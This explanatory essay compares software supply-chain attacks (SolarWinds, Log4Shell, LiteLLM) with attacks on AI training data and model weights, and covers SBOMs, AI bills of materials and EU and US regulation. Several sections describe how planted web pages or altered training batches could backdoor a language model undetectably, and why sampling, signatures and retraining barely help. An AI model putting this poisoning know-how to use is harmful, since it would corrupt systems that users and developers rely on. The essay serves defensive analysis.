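The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government report, mentions that the SolarWinds backdoor did nothing for its first 14 days on a customer's machine. Waiting three days to install updates would not have helped, because the security company FireEye discovered the attack only in December 2020, months after the first bad update.

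After the attack, SolarWinds redesigned how it builds software. *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes temporary build machines that disappear after each task, a signed record of every step, and builds meant to produce identical output each time. The company also builds in separate environments, one of which has no internet connection. If Sunspot had infected only one environment, that environment's output would have differed from the others. The design is a sensible response, but SolarWinds gives no figures to support its claim of "dramatic security improvements", such as how often comparing the outputs has caught something.

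The US government tried to change the whole industry. An executive order of May 2021 led to a requirement that companies selling software to federal agencies complete a form attesting that they followed certain secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office ended the requirement through Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), which left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes Vought's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the general rules for federal purchasing.

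SAFECode, an industry group, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes for the group that it did not find the form especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that it covered too few practices. Organisations with mature security programmes were always going to find the form easy, so SAFECode's view is little evidence of the burden on small companies.

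"Unproven" seems fair, because the form was mandatory across the government for less than two years, which is too short to show an effect on rare attacks. Signing it also doesn't test whether a vendor's systems are secure. SolarWinds' managers could have signed the form in good faith in the spring of 2020, while Sunspot was running on their build machines.

### Log4Shell: a flaw nobody could locate

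Log4j is a Java library that records what a program does, such as each failed login. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let Log4j fetch information from another server when a message contained a certain kind of instruction. They did not foresee that strangers can often control what a message contains. If a website recorded the usernames people entered when logging in, someone could enter an instruction instead, and Log4j would fetch a program from that person's server and run it. This flaw became known as Log4Shell.

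An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. The maintainers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and by 9 December people were discussing the flaw online. The official fix came out a day later. Three more releases followed that month as researchers found related flaws, so some organisations had to patch their systems several times.

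Most organizations responding to the Log4j vulnerability first had to find where they used the software. Thousands of other packages contain Log4j, often as a transitive dependency, and nobody had a list of where it was in use. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly what 16 people work in a year. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j and thought exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted, but it found that no one was collecting reliable figures.

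People often cite Log4j as the reason for software bills of materials (SBOMs). The Board asked groups representing organisations that already had SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers, so programs could not easily search them. This is stronger evidence against the SBOMs of 2021 than against better ones.

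Three measurements show how slowly the Log4j fix spread. Dark Reading's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* gives the figure for 2022, ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* gives the one for 2024, and Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* gives the one for 2025.

| Period | What was counted | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2022 | Log4j downloads from Maven Central, the main Java registry | 41% |
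| Late 2024 | Java applications monitored by Contrast Security | 12% |
| 2025 | Log4j downloads from Maven Central | 13% |

The fall from 41% to 13% is progress, but 13% of the 2025 downloads is still about 40 million. The share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. Sonatype sells tools for managing dependencies, and its figures count downloads, which automated builds inflate.

This evidence doesn't show which remedy helped. Sonatype says Log4Shell prompted the SBOM requirements in the May 2021 executive order, but the order came out seven months before the flaw became public. The decline could equally have come from ordinary updating, scanners, or old applications going out of use.

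### What an SBOM contains

In 2021 the NTIA, a US agency, set out the minimum fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM). *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) lists them as the component's name, version, unique identifier, supplier and dependencies, plus the SBOM's author and the time it was written. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated the list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), partly because the tools for making SBOMs have improved. It wrote the update with agencies from Europe, Asia and elsewhere.

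Few buyers can insist on a software bill of materials (SBOM). US regulators require one from makers of new internet-connected medical devices, and an EU law will soon require one for most software products. US federal agencies may ask for SBOMs but don't have to, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains.

With an accurate SBOM, the railway company could have found out within seconds on 24 March whether its server had one of the malicious versions of LiteLLM. The SBOM would not have kept that version out because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such lists come after a person or a coding model has chosen the version. An SBOM would not have helped at all against Sunspot, which altered one of Orion's own files and left the list of components correct.

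### Bills of materials for models and datasets

An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published minimum contents for one, under Italian and German leadership. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* and TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* describe its seven groups of fields:

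| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The bill itself: author, version, format, signature, date |
| System-level properties | The whole system, its software libraries, and how its parts handle user data |
| Models | The models in the system |
| Dataset properties | The data used at each stage of a model's life |
| Infrastructure | The physical and virtual machines it needs |
| Security properties | The measures that protect it |
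| Key performance indicators | How well it performs |

The guidance is voluntary, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance*. A company that wanted to follow it often couldn't fill in the fields for other people's models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested this on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials from the information on each model's page, then scored each bill out of 100.

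| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because every bill gets 20 points for fields that the tool fills in automatically, such as the version of the file format. The average model got fewer than six of the 30 points for datasets, limitations and similar matters.

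The tool's limits probably explain some of the gaps. It found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many model pages describe one. The dataset figure is more believable because uploaders can list datasets in a standard field. Of the models that cited a research paper, 64.93% named their datasets, compared with 35.35% of the others.

A dataset's name is also not enough to identify its contents. An entry that lists only "Common Crawl" doesn't show which month's crawl the developer used, how they filtered it, or whether the dishonest ticket broker's pages survived. A library's name and version identify exactly one set of files. To be as precise, a dataset's entry would need a hash, and if the dataset is a list of links, it would need a hash of every linked file.

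### Seven controls applied to three kinds of part

| Control | Library | Dataset | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Tools can list every package, including transitive ones | Usually names the sources, not the documents | Depends on the uploader naming the base model and data |
| Version pinning | Works, but keeps old flaws | Works for stored files; links also need hashes | Works |
| Signing | Identifies who released it | Identifies who compiled it, not who wrote the pages | Identifies who released it, not what it learned |
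| Reproducible builds | Possible for many packages | Possible if the raw data and filters are public | Rarely possible for outsiders |
| Code review | Slow but possible | Samples only | Nobody can read weights; testing is a partial substitute |
| Patching | Install a new version | Fixes future models only | Retrain, or train further and hope |
| Recall | The registry withdraws it; copies remain | Copies remain, and so do models trained on it | Copies remain, and so do fine-tuned versions |

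Pinning carries over best, because it needs only a fixed file and a hash. Its drawback is that a pinned library misses fixes, sometimes for years. In 2025, 99.58% of downloads of snappy, a Java compression library, were of a version with a known flaw. Sonatype attributes this to large systems pinning that version for stability. The railway loses less by pinning its base model, because model makers seldom publish fixes.

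Developers could keep much better inventories of their datasets than they usually do, by recording the address, date and hash of every document. At 200 bytes per document, a record of five billion documents would take up one terabyte, which is trivial for anyone training a large model. If a security researcher later reported that a stranger had bought a railway enthusiast's old domain, the developer could look up which documents came from it and when. The inventory would be useful in the same way as a list of where Log4j was installed, but it would not show whether the documents from that domain had changed the model.

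A valid signature doesn't prove that a component is safe, whether it is a library or a weights file. The altered version of SolarWinds' Orion software had one. A customer who suspects a signed library can still examine its code, but with a signed weights file they can do little more than ask the model test questions.

### Reading a trillion words

Code review does not scale to training data. Current models are trained on many trillions of words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so reading just one trillion would take about 33,000 people a full year.

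Sampling works for the railway's 20,000 letters but not for the web. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents among a billion and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random. The chance of seeing even one planted document is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.25%

A reviewer of training data would also have to recognise malicious text, and a program that reads all the data has the same problem. Code review also misses flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have found Log4Shell in 2013, but that the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no such reviewer. Log4j's developers said that automated tests would have missed it. More money can pay for a proper review of a software library, but not of a trillion words of training data.

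### Repeating a training run

Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM's gateway, published *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* after the first attack on LiteLLM. The article advised programmers to download important packages and compare them with the public source code. The comparison takes minutes and would have exposed the March releases. A programmer who does not trust a compiled library can often rebuild it from source.

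Training is much harder to repeat, even for an honest developer with the same data. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of chips working at once do not always add in the same order. Each update starts from the result of the last one, so these small differences build up and two runs gradually drift apart. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. An outsider would still need the data, the training code, the same kind of chips and a great deal of money.

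Some researchers try to record the training run. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which writes a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data and the finished model. Other tools use special hardware to prove which settings and data a training run used. These records could show that a developer used the dataset it claims, but not whether that dataset was poisoned, just as a provenance attestation for a library doesn't show whether its code is malicious.

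### Thompson's compiler

In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It describes a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. The backdoor depends on the compiler, the program that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run.

1. Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing, but a reader of the compiler's source code would see the change.
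2. Compilers are programs too, and people use an existing compiler to build the next version. Thompson therefore added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He built this compiler once, then deleted both changes from its source code. The source was now clean, but every compiler built with the altered one would contain the changes, and so would every compiler built with those.

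Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Sunspot, the malware used in the SolarWinds attack, was a cruder version of the compiler backdoor he described, since it had to keep running on the build machine.

Training resembles compilation in that data and training code go in and weights come out. An intruder could alter a batch of documents during training without changing the stored dataset, so even an auditor who read all of it would find no sign of the change. The dataset and the weights file could both have valid signatures.

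Software engineers can test for the kind of compiler backdoor Thompson described, but the test does not work for models. David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the final program is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless both original compilers had the same backdoor. The test requires a process that gives the same output every time. Two training runs usually produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch would not show that a model had been compromised.

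The self-copying step in Thompson's compiler has a looser counterpart in AI. Developers use existing models to rewrite web pages, write sample conversations and grade answers for the next model. A backdoored model used for one of these tasks might pass its behaviour on, but only through text or grades that the developer keeps and can inspect. That makes the backdoor less hidden than Thompson's, though only slightly when there are billions of words to check.

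### Taking a document back out

Installing a repaired library replaces the flawed one immediately, but upgrades can go wrong, and do so more often when a language model recommends them. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations from language models, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions did not exist.

Deleting a bad page from a dataset does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. The only sure way to undo its influence is to train again without it. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so in principle they could go back to the last copy from before the model saw the page. For a single page, this saves half the work on average. If an attacker's pages are scattered at random, it saves almost nothing. With n pages, the first one turns up on average after a fraction

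1 / (n + 1)

of the run. For 250 pages that is 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat 99.6% of the training.

Few developers would do this for a backdoor that might never cause harm. They would more likely train the model further to suppress the behaviour, which can work, though it is hard to confirm that it has. But if the railway finds bad answers among its own letters, it can delete them and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes hours or days on a set that small.

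Recalling a base model would be slower than replacing vulnerable versions of Log4j. Log4j had a free fix, worldwide publicity and a US government directive that gave federal agencies two weeks to act, yet four years later one download in eight was still a vulnerable version. A model recall would require every user to replace the model and repeat their own fine-tuning, and most of them could not be shown any fault in it.

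### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to:

- release products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years;
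- keep an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies, though they need not publish it;
- take care in choosing other people's components, including free ones;
- report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it, and share the repair if they have written one.

Listing only direct dependencies would have missed many copies of Log4j. The Act also deals mainly with code and does not specifically require anyone to check what a model learned. It does not cover ordinary websites, so it may not cover the railway's assistant unless the assistant comes as part of an app.

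The Act largely exempts volunteers. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties, and neither do those who publish software without making money from it. The Act calls foundations that support projects intended for commercial use "open-source software stewards". Stewards have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, who cannot fine them.

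The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing poisoned models. Its Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to take measures where appropriate against attacks on training data and pretrained components. Article 10 requires them to document where their data came from and examine it for problems. Morgan Lewis notes that the G7's bill of materials overlaps with the technical documentation these makers must prepare. But these duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An assistant that answers questions about tickets would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

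Makers of general-purpose models, such as the railway's base model, must already publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most powerful models must also protect those models against cyberattacks. The official template asks for the 10% of domains that supplied the most text. A broker with one small website would not appear, so the summary helps more with copyright questions than with poisoning. Makers of open models are exempt from some other paperwork but must still publish the summary, unlike a hobbyist who uploads a small specialised model.

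### Guidance in the United States

The US has no comparable federal law, but its agencies have published advice. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended its guide to secure software development to cover AI models. It advises developers to check where training data came from, look for signs of poisoning before using it, and protect weights as carefully as source code.

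In May 2025, CISA and partner agencies published a guide to securing AI data. It recommends hashes and signatures for datasets and describes attacks that involve buying expired domains or making well-timed edits to Wikipedia. TechInformed mentions other international guidance on AI supply chains, updated in March 2026, which warns about pretrained models and third-party datasets.

The advice is sound and mostly easy to follow, except that there is no reliable way to search for poisoning. All of it is voluntary. Federal agencies can still ask software suppliers to complete the standard form on secure development, but since January 2026 agencies have not been required to ask.

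### Vendors and volunteers

The best argument for putting obligations on vendors is that maintainers have usually already released a safer version. Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components downloaded in 2025 had one available, and that only about 0.5% of components had no fix. A law that pushed maintainers to work faster would do little to solve this problem. The companies that build products choose which versions to include, profit from those products, and can spread the cost of updating over many customers. A fine would also give their managers a reason to remove dangerous libraries before they cause trouble, which Sonatype says nobody in those companies gets credit for.

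Open-source organisations objected strongly to early drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act, which they feared would make volunteers legally responsible for code they had given away. Some volunteers might have stopped publishing their code. The final text resolves most of this objection, but companies can still pass security work on to volunteers. In January 2022 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, published an email from a large company that demanded answers about Log4j within 24 hours. Curl does not use Log4j. Stenberg had no contract with the company and offered to answer once it signed one.

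More companies will send such questions as they prepare for December 2027, because they have to show that they chose their components with care. The Act does not require them to pay the people they ask. The duty could still help volunteers if vendors shared the work, since a company that must review a library anyway can send its maintainer a repair along with the complaint. Vendors often can't repair datasets and models themselves. If the railway found that its assistant favoured the broker, it could report this to the makers of the base model, but only they could search the training data for his pages.
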